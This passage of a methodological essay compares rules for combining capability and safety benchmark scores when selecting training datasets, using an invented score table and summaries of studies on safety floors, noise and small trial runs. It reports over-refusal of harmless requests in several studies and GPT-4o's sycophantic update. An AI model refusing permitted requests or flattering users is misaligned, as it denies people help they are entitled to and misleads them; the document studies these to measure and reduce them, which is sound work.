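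The study assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score on that task, doesn't affect scores on other tasks and leaves every rival unchanged. Leaked data often help less than assumed and can damage other abilities, so the real shares may be higher.

The results also cover typical models, many of them far from the top, whereas a developer's candidates often have similar scores. Training on five of the 57 MMLU subjects would put 14% of models in first place under the arithmetic mean and 5% under the mean win rate. In the invented table, raising only A's jailbreak resistance score to the maximum would put A first on both the raw total, by 532 to 528, and the Borda count, by 10 to 8. Win rates give little protection with so few candidates and benchmarks.

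HELM originally used the mean win rate because its tests had different scales, but its 2025 HELM Capabilities leaderboard uses the mean score. Its developers objected that win rates depend on which models are compared and are sensitive to tiny score differences.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Another remedy is to prepare all the models equally. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned each of 61 models on the training questions for each of 24 benchmarks, then tested it on that benchmark's test questions. They trained for five passes at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a third set of questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

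Agreement between benchmarks rose for 274 of the 276 pairs, and the average Kendall's τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. For the two maths benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The largest pattern in the scores accounted for 86% of the variation, up from 70%. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from differences in how well each model's earlier training had prepared it for particular tests. When benchmarks agree this closely, the choice of aggregation rule matters less.

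The method measures how good a model can become after further training, so it suits a developer choosing pretraining data or a starting point for later stages, but not one who will release the model as it is. The study covered only capability benchmarks and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Safety is a harder case because teaching every candidate model to refuse the kinds of requests in a safety benchmark could erase the difference the developer wants to measure.

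Fine-tuning once for each pairing of seven benchmarks and three datasets would also take 21 extra runs, even with one learning rate, and many benchmarks have no training questions. Testing the leading candidates on new questions in a different format takes less compute. If a dataset's advantage disappears, it probably came from familiarity with the test.

### Who sets the weights

Weights can also come from people's preferences. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, introduce BenchAlign, which learns a weight for every question from judgments about which of two models is better. A model's score *s* is the weighted sum of its results on the questions. Training minimises the sum of

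log(1 + e^(−(*s_i* − *s_j*)))

over all pairs in which the judge prefers model *i* to model *j*. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the weighted benchmark score as the log-strength.

A test of BenchAlign, a method that learns how to weight benchmark results, used about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. Reward models, used in place of human judges, ranked the language models by their answers to IFEval, a separate test of following instructions. After learning weights from smaller models, BenchAlign matched one reward model's helpfulness ranking for 78% of pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters, compared with 54% for unweighted benchmarks and 68% for the single best task. With a different reward model, BenchAlign and the best single task both reached 62%. How much the learned weights help therefore depends on which reward model's rankings they are trained to match.

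The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers identified those 20 only in hindsight. A developer with three datasets would have to use question weights estimated from public models. Weights that predict helpfulness may also be small for safety questions, or even negative if refusals make a model seem less helpful.

For a single release decision, it is more practical for the people responsible to set the weights themselves before anyone sees the scores. They should publish the weight of each category as well as each benchmark, because equal weights on seven benchmarks look neutral but give capability 57% of the total when four of the seven measure it. They should also report how much the weights can change before a different option wins.

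The next table does this for capability in the invented example, with the remaining weight split equally between request handling and jailbreak resistance.

| Rule | Winner at low capability weights | Capability weight above which A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | B | 50% |
| Borda count | B | 60% |
| Raw mean | C | 89% |

Giving capability 30% or 45% of the weight leads to the same choice under each of these rules, but whether that choice is B or C depends on the rule. With a weighted mean, C beats B whenever jailbreak resistance has more than 1/31 of the weight, or about 3%. With majority comparison, jailbreak resistance needs more than half the weight for C to win. Under all these weights, a high enough capability score can still make up for any safety failure, and a developer can prevent that only by setting a minimum safety score.

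## Minimum safety scores and shortlists

A safety floor is a minimum score on a safety benchmark. The developer sets a floor for each safety benchmark, rejects every candidate dataset that scores below any of them, and uses a second rule to choose one of the rest. If every candidate fails, the developer chooses none.

Suppose the developer requires the same minimum score on all three safety benchmarks in the invented table, then chooses the dataset with the highest mean capability score among those that pass.

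| Floor | Datasets that pass | Dataset selected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | A, B and C | A |
| 60 | B and C | B |
| 75 | C | C |
| 80 | None | None |

The developer now makes the value judgement when setting the minimum safety score instead of when choosing the weights. A developer who sets the minimum after seeing the scores can make any of the three datasets win, so it is better to set it beforehand, based on how much misuse the released model must withstand.

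Whether a dataset passes depends only on its own scores, so adding a weaker variant of dataset A to the candidates cannot help or hurt A. No candidate can beat the winner on every benchmark, because that candidate would also pass and would have a higher capability mean.

The choice also depends on the second rule. With a floor of 60, ranking by the capability mean puts B first, but ranking by the raw mean of all seven benchmarks puts C first. Scoring 90 on jailbreak resistance instead of 60 does not raise C's capability mean.

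### Candidates close to a floor

With a floor, a small measurement error can change whether a dataset passes. Suppose the jailbreak benchmark has 300 prompts and B would score 62 on an unlimited number of similar prompts. B would still fall below a floor of 60 by chance about a quarter of the time, and the developer would reject a good candidate. A dataset with a true score of 58 would also pass about a quarter of the time.

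Adding safety benchmarks makes the developer more likely to reject a good dataset. If a good dataset has a 10% chance of failing each test and the errors are independent, it has a 27% chance of failing at least one of three tests and an 88% chance of failing at least one of 20. The developer can retest datasets that score just below a floor, but should also retest those just above it. Retesting only the datasets that failed would raise the unsafe dataset's chance of passing from about a quarter to more than 40%.

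*The Safety Operator* (2026) set a limit on over-refusal that some of its chosen versions later exceeded, though it adjusted the effect of a model's safety instructions, not its training data. The researchers first looked for versions that reduced successful attacks without increasing over-refusal, but one of their methods produced none. They then allowed over-refusal to rise by up to 1.5 percentage points and kept ten versions. On new test prompts, the increases ranged from 1.05 to 1.89 points. All ten versions still reduced successful attacks, in the best case from 13.8% to 9.1%.

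### No-regression rules in practice

A developer can also use the current dataset's scores as floors, so a replacement must score at least as high on every benchmark. In the invented table, this rule keeps whichever dataset the developer already uses, because switching to any other would lower at least one score.

Allowing small losses makes replacement possible, but the losses can add up. With a tolerance of two points per benchmark, dataset B can replace A, and C can then replace B. C is three points below A on every capability benchmark, so it could not have replaced A directly. Comparing every new dataset with one fixed reference prevents this drift.

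Public examples of a developer using a safety floor to choose training data are hard to find. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection tests new data sources for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Reflection trains small models on half new data and half data from the previous large run, then looks for unwanted effects on capabilities. *Olmix* (2026), a paper on choosing data mixtures, sets a hard limit on how often training repeats the same data. Applying the limit only when choosing the final mixture worked better than also restricting the trial mixtures, probably because the wider range of trials gave more information. Trial datasets that fail a safety floor may also provide useful information for choosing the final dataset.

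OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thresholds for releasing models. Before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, mostly over harm by malicious users, but it had no deployment test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). Some expert testers said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

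A minimum safety score protects only against the failures that its benchmarks measure. OpenAI believes that several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone may have combined to cause the problem. A developer who adds several data sources should therefore test the final mixture as well as each source.

### Safety-first ordering

Lexicographic ordering takes a score table and an order of priority for the benchmarks, and returns a full ranking. The developer compares datasets on the most important benchmark and uses the next one only to break ties. C wins if jailbreak resistance comes first, but if harmful-request refusal comes first, B wins by 80 to 79, despite C's 30-point lead on jailbreak resistance. Because exact ties are rare, the first benchmark usually determines the whole ranking and is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

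Counting small safety gaps as ties gives the other benchmarks some influence but, unlike a fixed floor, can create a cycle. Suppose three datasets score 80, 78 and 76 on safety and 70, 71 and 72 on capability, and the developer treats safety gaps of up to two points as ties. The second dataset beats the first on capability, and the third beats the second the same way. But the first beats the third on safety, because their four-point gap is too large to count as a tie.

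*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) applied safety-first ordering to pairs of answers within a preference dataset. A Llama model wrote several answers to each prompt, rated them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and wrote an improved answer. The preferred answer in each training pair was the more harmless one, or the more helpful one if both were equally harmless.

GPT-4o rated the resulting model 9.90 for harmlessness and 7.14 for helpfulness. Four models trained on pairs chosen by a weighted sum scored 9.30 to 9.90 for harmlessness and 5.94 to 6.85 for helpfulness. The ordering may explain little of this difference, because the weighted versions seem to have used only first drafts. The researchers' own method also used improved answers, which they kept only if they beat all the first drafts on both qualities. Any weighted sum would prefer those answers too.

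*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a milder rule as a baseline. The rule selects the more helpful answer if both are harmless, and the less harmful answer otherwise. This works like a minimum safety score, because an answer gains nothing from being safer than the "harmless" label requires.

### The best worst score

The maximin rule selects the dataset whose lowest benchmark score is highest. In the invented table, the lowest scores are 50 for A, 60 for B and 70 for C, so C wins. After min–max rescaling, they become 0, 0.25 and 0, so B wins. Maximin therefore needs comparable scales, as averaging does.

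The hardest benchmark can also determine the result, however unimportant it is. If the developer added a difficult exam on which A scored 22, B 21 and C 20, A would win.

Some methods for mixing training data, such as DoReMi, use a similar rule. *CausalMix* (2026) explains that DoReMi sets the share of each domain, or type of text, by training a small model to do well even on its worst domain. *ProMix* (2026), which mixes data for training robots, warns that this can overweight the domains with the highest error, which are typically the noisiest. To correct for this, it measures each error relative to a reference model's error. A developer using maximin could likewise subtract a reference model's score on each benchmark, so that a hard test does not automatically decide the result.

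### Vetoes

The ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, combine majority voting with vetoes. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, defines the simplest version, ELECTRE I. The developer gives each benchmark a weight and a veto threshold, and sets the share of the total weight needed for a majority. Dataset X outranks dataset Y if both of these conditions hold:

- The benchmarks on which X scores at least as high as Y have the required share of the weight.
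- Y does not lead X on any benchmark by more than that benchmark's veto threshold.

No dataset on the resulting shortlist outranks another, and each excluded dataset is outranked by at least one on the list. If datasets outrank each other in a cycle, the developer merges them before making the shortlist.

Suppose each benchmark in the invented table has equal weight, four of seven make a majority, and only the safety benchmarks have vetoes.

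| Veto threshold | Outranking results | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | None | A, B and C |
| 10 to just under 30 | A over B | A and C |
| 30 to just under 40 | A over B, B over C | A and C |
| 40 or more | A over B and C, B over C | A |

The veto protects a candidate with an exceptional safety score. C's 40-point lead on jailbreak resistance can therefore stop A from eliminating C, but it cannot eliminate A. A developer who would never release a model that resists only half of jailbreak attempts needs a floor, which removes any candidate with an unacceptable score.

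Bouyssou suggests finding a criterion's veto threshold by imagining two options. The first is among the worst on that criterion and the second is among the best, but the first is better on every other criterion. The developer narrows the gap on that criterion until the first option becomes acceptable, then sets the threshold slightly above the remaining gap.

In *Electre Methods*, Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010) show how a veto differs from an average by comparing two options scored out of 10 on four criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 to 8.100, but it trails by 3.1 on the last criterion, so a veto threshold of 3 prevents it from outranking the second. They acknowledge that adding or removing options can change how most ELECTRE methods order the others. Some later versions avoid this by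 sorting each option into fixed categories using only its own scores.

### The Pareto set

The Pareto set contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. Finding it requires only the score table, without weights or thresholds, and produces an unordered shortlist. In the invented table, all three datasets belong to the set because each scores highest on at least one benchmark.

Duplicating a benchmark can change the Smith set but not the Pareto set. However, the Pareto set becomes less useful as the developer adds different benchmarks. If two datasets are equally good and the benchmarks are independent, one will beat the other on all seven benchmarks about once in 64 comparisons. With 20 benchmarks, this happens about once in 500,000, so almost every dataset stays on the shortlist. A lucky lead of a tenth of a point on one benchmark is enough to keep a poor dataset on it.

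In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) used a Pareto set to choose mixtures of fine-tuning data. Each one-million-token mixture combined data for resisting multi-turn attacks, answering harmless borderline requests and following instructions. In each of five rounds, they trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 8B and scored it from 1 to 5 on each of these three skills. An AI agent read the results and the types of failure, then proposed the next mixture. It could change the share of each dataset, the weights of categories within it, and which failures to focus on.

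| Model | Safety | Benign requests | Instruction following | Data shares, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 | – |
| Round 0 | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 | 50/30/20 |
| Round 1 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 | 40/40/20 |
| Round 2 | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 | 35/45/20 |
| Round 3 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 | 35/45/20 |
| Round 4 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 | 35/45/20 |

The Pareto set contained the original model and rounds 2 and 4. Choosing among them still required a value judgement. Among the models with a safety score of at least 4, round 2 has the best instruction-following score. Raising the minimum to 4.5 changes the choice to round 4. A strict no-regression rule selects the original model, because every mixture made it worse at answering harmless requests.

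The last three rounds used the same shares of each dataset but had quite different safety scores. Dou and Yang attribute the difference to the choice of examples within each dataset, but each round had only one training run, so some of it could be chance.

They then used separate benchmarks to compare the round 4 model with the original and with a model trained on one random mixture of the same size.

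| Test | Original | Random mixture | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks: X-Teaming | 76% | 1% | 15% |
| Successful attacks: ActorAttack | 51% | 21.5% | 26% |
| Successful attacks: Crescendo | 91% | 17% | 63% |
| Harmless requests refused: OKTest | 4.0% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| Harmless requests refused: PHTest | 11.0% | 36.3% | 9.3% |
| Instruction following: IFEval | 74.7% | 47.3% | 78.2% |

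The round 4 model was far more useful than the random-mixture model, but less safe on all three attack tests. If the developer required models to resist at least half of the attacks of each type, only the random-mixture model would pass, even though it refused over a third of PHTest's harmless requests. If the developer also required models to answer at least 75% of the harmless requests on each test, none of the three models would pass. The developer would then have to lower a minimum score or make new data.

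The comparison does not show that the agent's search is better than simpler methods. The search had five attempts and the baseline had one, and Dou and Yang did not compare the agent's search with a random search of the same length.

### Rankings that leave disputed pairs unordered

The Pareto set leaves out a dataset only when another ranks higher on every benchmark. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) instead uses the benchmarks' rankings to sort datasets into ordered tiers, with a dissent threshold τ below one-half. One dataset can be placed in a higher tier than another only if the placement contradicts the rankings of at most a share τ of the benchmarks. Datasets in the same tier are not ranked against each other.

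To build the tiers, the developer draws an arrow from X to Y whenever more than a share τ of the benchmarks rank X at least as high as Y. The arrow means Y cannot go in a higher tier than X. If arrows lead from X to Y and back, directly or through other candidates, X and Y share a tier. The remaining arrows determine the order of the tiers.

In the invented table, the method puts all three datasets in one tier until τ reaches 3/7, when it ranks them A, B, C. The developer must therefore overrule three of the seven benchmarks to get any order. B beats C on six benchmarks, but below 3/7 both stay in A's tier because the benchmarks disagree about how they compare with A. If a safety floor of 60 removes A first, the method ranks B above C once τ reaches 1/7.

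Kadekodi and colleagues prove that adding a candidate can merge tiers, as A does here, but can never reverse the order of two candidates or separate two that share a tier. They also prove that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, is alone in the top tier at a high enough τ. This makes A the winner again, so the method shows disagreement but doesn't protect a minority of safety benchmarks.

Tests of the method used five collections of human preferences, including rankings of law schools and sushi. With the highest threshold below one-half, the method found a single winner in four collections but a complete order in only one. For 175 computer science departments, it left 95.5% of pairs unordered.

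Randomly removing 10% of the preferences reversed none of the method's comparisons, but up to 4.8% of those made by the Borda count and up to 29.5% of those made by Kemeny aggregation. The method is more stable partly because it makes fewer comparisons, and a pair it leaves unordered cannot reverse.

They also used the method to combine five people's judgments of which chatbot conversations were toxic, then trained a classifier on the combined labels. Its average error rate, measured against the judgments of 118 other people, was 39.9%, compared with 44.5% using labels based on the Borda count. This is evidence about labelling training data, but not about choosing between datasets.

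### Should capability ever make up for lost safety?

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a single weighted score is valid only if the goals are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimate to trade against one another. They say a helpful answer does not make a privacy violation acceptable. On this view, even a very large weight on safety is a mistake, because enough helpfulness could still outweigh a violation.

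Their argument concerns a model's individual actions, while a score table shows how often failures occur. Even C fails on 10% of jailbreak attempts, so a developer who releases it accepts some failures in return for a useful model. A developer who refused every such tradeoff would have to choose the safest model, however little it could do.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for balancing safety and helpfulness. Since training for either can harm the other, it measures them separately and looks for efficient compromises. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, add that people value helpfulness and harmlessness differently. They train one model that accepts different weights for the two. Adjustable weights would suit differences in taste better than dangerous requests, because the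 user who chooses the weights may not be the person who gets hurt.

The case for a minimum safety score is strongest when a failure could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, as when a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon. It is weaker for borderline requests, where refusing and answering can both be mistakes. A developer could set a strict minimum for dangerous requests and weigh borderline ones against capability, but this requires separate scores, and many safety benchmarks combine the two.

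## Measurement noise and small trial runs

A small measurement error can move a dataset above or below a safety floor, and it can also change which dataset wins under other rules. Every score is an estimate, so all 21 scores in the invented table would change a little if the developer retrained the three models and tested them on new questions.

### Sources of error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have asked. If a model would answer a share *p* of all such questions correctly, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of

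√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With *p* = 0.7 and 300 questions, this is 2.6 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

The error in the score gap between two datasets is often smaller, because the models trained on them answer the same questions and only those that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. Suppose dataset A's model leads dataset B's by two points on a 300-question coding test, with 18 questions that only A's model solves and 12 that only B's solves. The standard error of the lead is about √30 / 300, or 1.8 points. If the models differed on 90 questions instead of 30, the standard error would be about 3.2 points.

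A model that chooses its words partly at random can also score differently each time it answers the same questions. In *DataSense-Bench*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to pick small training subsets for a Qwen model, then trained the model on each subset and tested it. On BFCL, a test of using software tools, the scores of the model trained on a random subset had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across three evaluation seeds. The agents' top-ranked subsets beat the random one by only 0.4 to 1.8 points on average.

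Training adds another error, because a random seed sets the order of the data and, in pretraining, the initial weights. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 pretraining corpora. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs reached two points of accuracy on most benchmarks. Reducing this error requires more training runs, because adding test questions does not affect it.

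The wording and format of the test prompts also matter, because a dataset whose examples happen to look like them may gain more than the others. A change that moves every dataset's score equally has no effect on the ranking.

The best dataset for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Repeating the small runs does not solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how well each dataset works for small models.

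### How noise changes the winner

An ordinal rule counts even a 0.1-point lead as a full vote, so an error of about that size can give the vote to a different dataset. The same error moves the mean of seven benchmarks by about 0.01 points.

Suppose the invented table shows the true scores, and each new measurement adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The next table gives the chance that each dataset wins.

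| Rule | Winner without noise | A wins | B wins | C wins | Tie or cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | C | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Borda count | B | 13% | 47% | 22% | 18% |
| Majority | A | 23% | 45% | 21% | 11% |

The mean is reliable here because C's lead comes from a 30-point gap and because independent errors partly cancel. Majority comparison usually fails to select A, the dataset it would choose without noise. A beats B by four to three only if it leads on all four capability benchmarks. With noise, a two-point lead still appears as a lead 76% of the time on one benchmark, but only 33% of the time on all four. To raise A's chance of winning to 99%, the developer would have to cut the error to half a point, which takes 16 times as many measurements.

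These results depend on the errors being independent, but a lucky training run may raise all of a dataset's scores together. If the whole two-point error were shared, C would win on the mean only about 88% of the time, because averaging cannot cancel a shared error. Dataset A would win the majority vote 69% of the time, because its four narrow leads would hold or disappear together. Real errors are probably partly shared and partly independent, so the developer needs to measure them.

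Treating small gaps between scores as ties is a partial remedy. In its search for cycles, *Beyond Arrow* counted a benchmark as abstaining when two scores were nearly equal. The developer could set the threshold for a tie from the measured error. But abstentions can create cycles, and they can change the winner by themselves, as the earlier example with B and C showed.

### Resampling questions and training runs

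The bootstrap estimates how often a result would hold in a new measurement. It creates new score tables by resampling the developer's existing results.

1. For each benchmark, draw as many questions as it contains, with replacement, so that some questions appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every dataset.
2. If there are several training runs per dataset, draw from those runs with replacement too, keeping all of a run's benchmark results together. Do the same for prompt wordings.
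3. Recalculate the whole table, including any rescaling, and apply the aggregation rule and the safety floors.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often each dataset wins, how often there is a tie or cycle, and how often no dataset passes the floors.

Resampling the same questions for every dataset accounts for some questions being hard regardless of the dataset, and keeping each run's results together accounts for errors that the benchmarks share. With only three runs per dataset, resampling understates the standard deviation between runs by about 18% on average, and with one run it misses the variation between runs completely.

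*Beyond Arrow* used this kind of bootstrap on finished models in the MMLU resampling described earlier. The majority winner stayed the same in 87.1% of samples on average, but the whole ranking did so in only 75.6%. A developer who will keep only one dataset can therefore often be more confident in the winner than in the order below it.

When the researchers recalculated only response time, the winner stayed the same in 98.2% of samples, so most of the instability came from accuracy and answer length. They also changed response times directly. The winner stayed the same under every possible combination of changes of up to 1% in 98.2% of cases, and of up to 10% in 85.5% of cases.

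A dataset's share of wins shows how fragile the decision is, not how likely the dataset is to be the best. In the noise example, B wins nearly twice as often as A, even though A is the true majority winner. If two datasets each win about half of the samples, the developer can retrain both with new seeds, or accept that the scores do not separate them and choose on other grounds, such as cost or a better record on the most important safety test.

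### What small trial runs predict

Magnusson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on choosing data with small models. They trained 1,050 models, one for every combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The corpora included well-known web collections, filtered versions of them, and mixtures. They tested every model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, all of which measure capability.

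The measure of success was decision accuracy, the share of the 300 pairs of corpora in which the small models give the same winner as the one-billion-parameter models. The winner at one billion parameters is the corpus with the higher average score over three seeds. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Without ties, decision accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's τ between the small-model and large-model rankings.

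Models with 150 million parameters, each using roughly 2% of the compute of a full-size run, reached a decision accuracy of about 80% on the average of all ten benchmarks. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extrapolating it. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one small size.

The benchmarks differed greatly in how much computing they needed to give reliable decisions. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, needed about one hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train the full-size models. HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose a sensible ending to a passage, needed much more. Decisions based on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guesses until the researchers used partly trained full-size models.

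Much of this difference comes from how far apart the corpora score and how much one corpus's score varies between seeds. A benchmark is useful when the gap between corpora is large compared with the variation between seeds. MMLU scores varied little between seeds, while ARC Easy separated the corpora widely. A developer can calculate both quantities from a few repeated trial runs before deciding which benchmarks to include.

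A benchmark that is too hard for small models distorts some combination rules more than others. If every model scores close to random guessing, the raw scores are nearly equal and barely change how the datasets compare on the mean. But a Borda count or majority comparison uses only the order of the scores, so the benchmark adds a random vote. Min–max rescaling also magnifies the small differences between scores.

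A finer measurement than the number of correct answers sometimes helps. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model starts to choose it. Using this probability raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80% on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, but made little difference on two maths benchmarks. For models close to the full size, counting correct answers was usually the better guide.

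Predictions become harder when another training stage follows. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, which differed in pretraining data or training objective, to predict which of two variants would do better after fine-tuning. Choosing by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was right for only 33–38% of pairs, worse than guessing. The best single indicator for each type of task was right for 70–77%. A classifier that combined five indicators was still wrong about a quarter of the time, mostly on pairs with small differences.

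Neither study included safety benchmarks, so the 80% figure may not apply to refusals or jailbreak resistance. One reason for caution is that, among the models Tice and colleagues trained, the one trained on extra stories of misaligned AI ranked worst before post-training but not after it.

### Why agreement does not limit regret

Decision accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, so swapping two nearly identical datasets lowers it as much as swapping the best and the worst. A developer who will keep only one dataset cares more about regret, which is how much worse the chosen dataset actually is than the best one available.

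Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, asks how large the regret could be for a given level of agreement. Suppose a trial run ranks the worst of the 25 corpora first and puts the other 24 in the correct order. The developer would choose the worst corpus even though the trial run ordered 276 of the 300 pairs correctly, a decision accuracy of 92%. Only the 24 pairs that include the worst corpus would be wrong.

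No smaller model size in *DataDecide* had a decision accuracy above 89% in Viola's audit, so decision accuracy alone cannot rule out the largest possible regret, 7.6 points of average accuracy. The actual choices were better than that, but the chosen corpus was within one point of the best for only four of the 13 smaller sizes.

Even if small trial models rank the options correctly on every benchmark, their combined scores can still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the original invented table gives the true scores of full-size models, and small trial models score as follows.

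| Candidate dataset | Each of the four capability benchmarks | Harmful-request refusal | Benign-request compliance | Jailbreak resistance | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 62 | 62 | 31 | 45 |
| C | 35 | 61 | 61 | 32 | 42 |

The trial ranks the three datasets correctly on all seven benchmarks, but it overstates the gaps in capability and understates the gap in jailbreak resistance. As a result, A has the highest mean in the trial but the lowest at full size, where it scores 68.9 against 75.4 for C. The regret from choosing A is 6.6 points.

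An ordinal rule would avoid this error because it gives the same result for both tables. Ordinal rules are more sensitive to small random errors, but a change of scale doesn't affect them if it preserves each benchmark's order. A developer who wants the highest mean at full size needs trial runs that predict the sizes of the gaps as well as the order.

Viola proves a general version of this result. If a measure of agreement uses only the order within each benchmark, the developer can still pick the undominated candidate with the lowest mean, even when the measure has a perfect value. When safety and capability conflict, few candidates are dominated, so ruling out dominated candidates is a weak guarantee.

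A high correlation between all the small-model and large-model scores can also mislead because some benchmarks are easier than others at every size, which raises the correlation even if the small models cannot tell the datasets apart. The 530-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.977 with the full-size ones, but even that did not rule out choosing the worst corpus for each benchmark separately. In practice, sizes with higher agreement tended to have lower regret on that task, so these measures are useful for comparing trial methods, but they don't limit the loss from a single decision.

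Picking the wrong winner can also cause little regret. In the tool-use experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the agent Opus 5 put its five training subsets in roughly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. It never ranked the best subset first in three attempts, but its second choice scored only 0.4 points higher on average than its first. Developers with records of past trial runs and the full-size models that followed can calculate the regret in points on the score they care about.

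### Choosing a rule by its consistency

Noise can also be used to choose between aggregation rules. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) split the voters at random into two groups and apply each rule to each group. They measure the Kendall distance between the two rankings, counting a tie as half a disagreement, and average it over many splits. They select the rule with the smallest average distance.

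They first tested it on simulated rankings with a known correct order. In these simulations, the most consistent rule also came closest to the correct order. That rule was Kemeny aggregation when the rankings came from the Mallows model, and fitting the Plackett–Luce model when they came from that model.

Real data gave more varied results. For 119 proposals to use a telescope, the researchers split the reviewers' scores for each proposal in half and ranked the proposals using each half. The distance between the two rankings was 36% of the maximum when proposals were ranked by average score, 41% by highest score and 44% by lowest score. On rankings of proposals for another telescope, Kemeny aggregation was less consistent than the Borda count, though the program had only 15 minutes per split to search for the Kemeny ranking. In 21 of 25 American local elections, at least one rule gave identical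 rankings in both halves, though which rule did so varied.

A consistent rule can still be wrong. For example, a rule that ranks the datasets alphabetically is perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring that all candidates be treated equally and all voters be treated equally, but a rule can meet those conditions and still consistently ignore a minority of benchmarks.

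Suppose the developer extends the invented table to 12 capability benchmarks, all with the same scores as the original four, and keeps the three safety benchmarks. In about 96% of random splits, capability benchmarks outnumber safety benchmarks in both halves, so majority comparison ranks the datasets A-B-C in both. The mean never gives the same ranking in both halves, because it ranks C above B in the half with the jailbreak benchmark and B above C in the other. The method would therefore lead the developer to choose majority comparison, which selects A, the least safe dataset. The mean selects C on the full table.

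The mean looks unreliable here only because one half has no test of jailbreak resistance, which a single benchmark measures. Splitting voters into random halves makes sense when they are interchangeable, as reviewers of the same proposals roughly are. A developer can instead split the questions within each benchmark, so that both halves contain every benchmark. The comparison then measures how sensitive each rule is to the choice of questions, without rewarding a rule for ignoring a quality that only one benchmark measures.

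## How the rule changes which alignment data is selected

The next table shows which dataset the developer would choose under each rule in the invented example, first from A, B and C, and then after adding D, the weaker variant of A. As before, each floor applies to all three safety benchmarks, and the developer chooses the dataset with the highest capability mean among those that pass.

| Rule | Choice from A, B and C | Choice after adding D | Kind of dataset the rule tends to favour |
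|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | C | C | One with a single large gain |
| Min–max rescaled mean | A | A | A specialist in what most benchmarks measure |
| Min–max rescaled mean, by category | B | A | An all-rounder, though extra candidates can change this |
| Borda count and Bradley–Terry | B | A | An all-rounder, though extra candidates can change this |
| Majority | A | A | A specialist in what most benchmarks measure |
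| Kemeny | A | A | A specialist in what most benchmarks measure |
| Majority, one vote per group | B | B | An all-rounder |
| Floor of 50 | A | A | The most capable dataset |
| Floor of 60 | B | B | The most capable dataset with moderate safety |
| Floor of 75 | C | C | The safest dataset |

These tendencies depend on both the rule and the benchmarks. With more safety benchmarks than capability ones, majority comparison could favour a safety specialist instead. A 30-point gain in coding would raise the raw mean as much as C's gain in jailbreak resistance.

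Several projects have compared real candidate datasets under more than one rule, or published enough scores for others to do so. Most measured only capability.

### Four pretraining corpora

In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) compared their new collection of multilingual web text with its predecessor, HPLT 2.0, and with FineWeb and MADLAD-400. For each language, they trained one model of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each collection and kept the rest of the set-up fixed. Each model took about 3,000 hours of GPU time. They started with 127 evaluation tasks in nine languages and kept 26 in seven. They dropped tasks that gave unreliable results, such as scores that stayed near chance or varied too much with the wording of the prompt.

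They rescaled each score between random guessing and the maximum, averaged the results within each type of task, and then averaged the types to get one score per language. They combined the languages in three ways:

- the average of the language scores
- the average rank, after ranking the four corpora by their score in each language
- the Borda count, which they applied to the tasks within each language before combining the seven resulting rankings.

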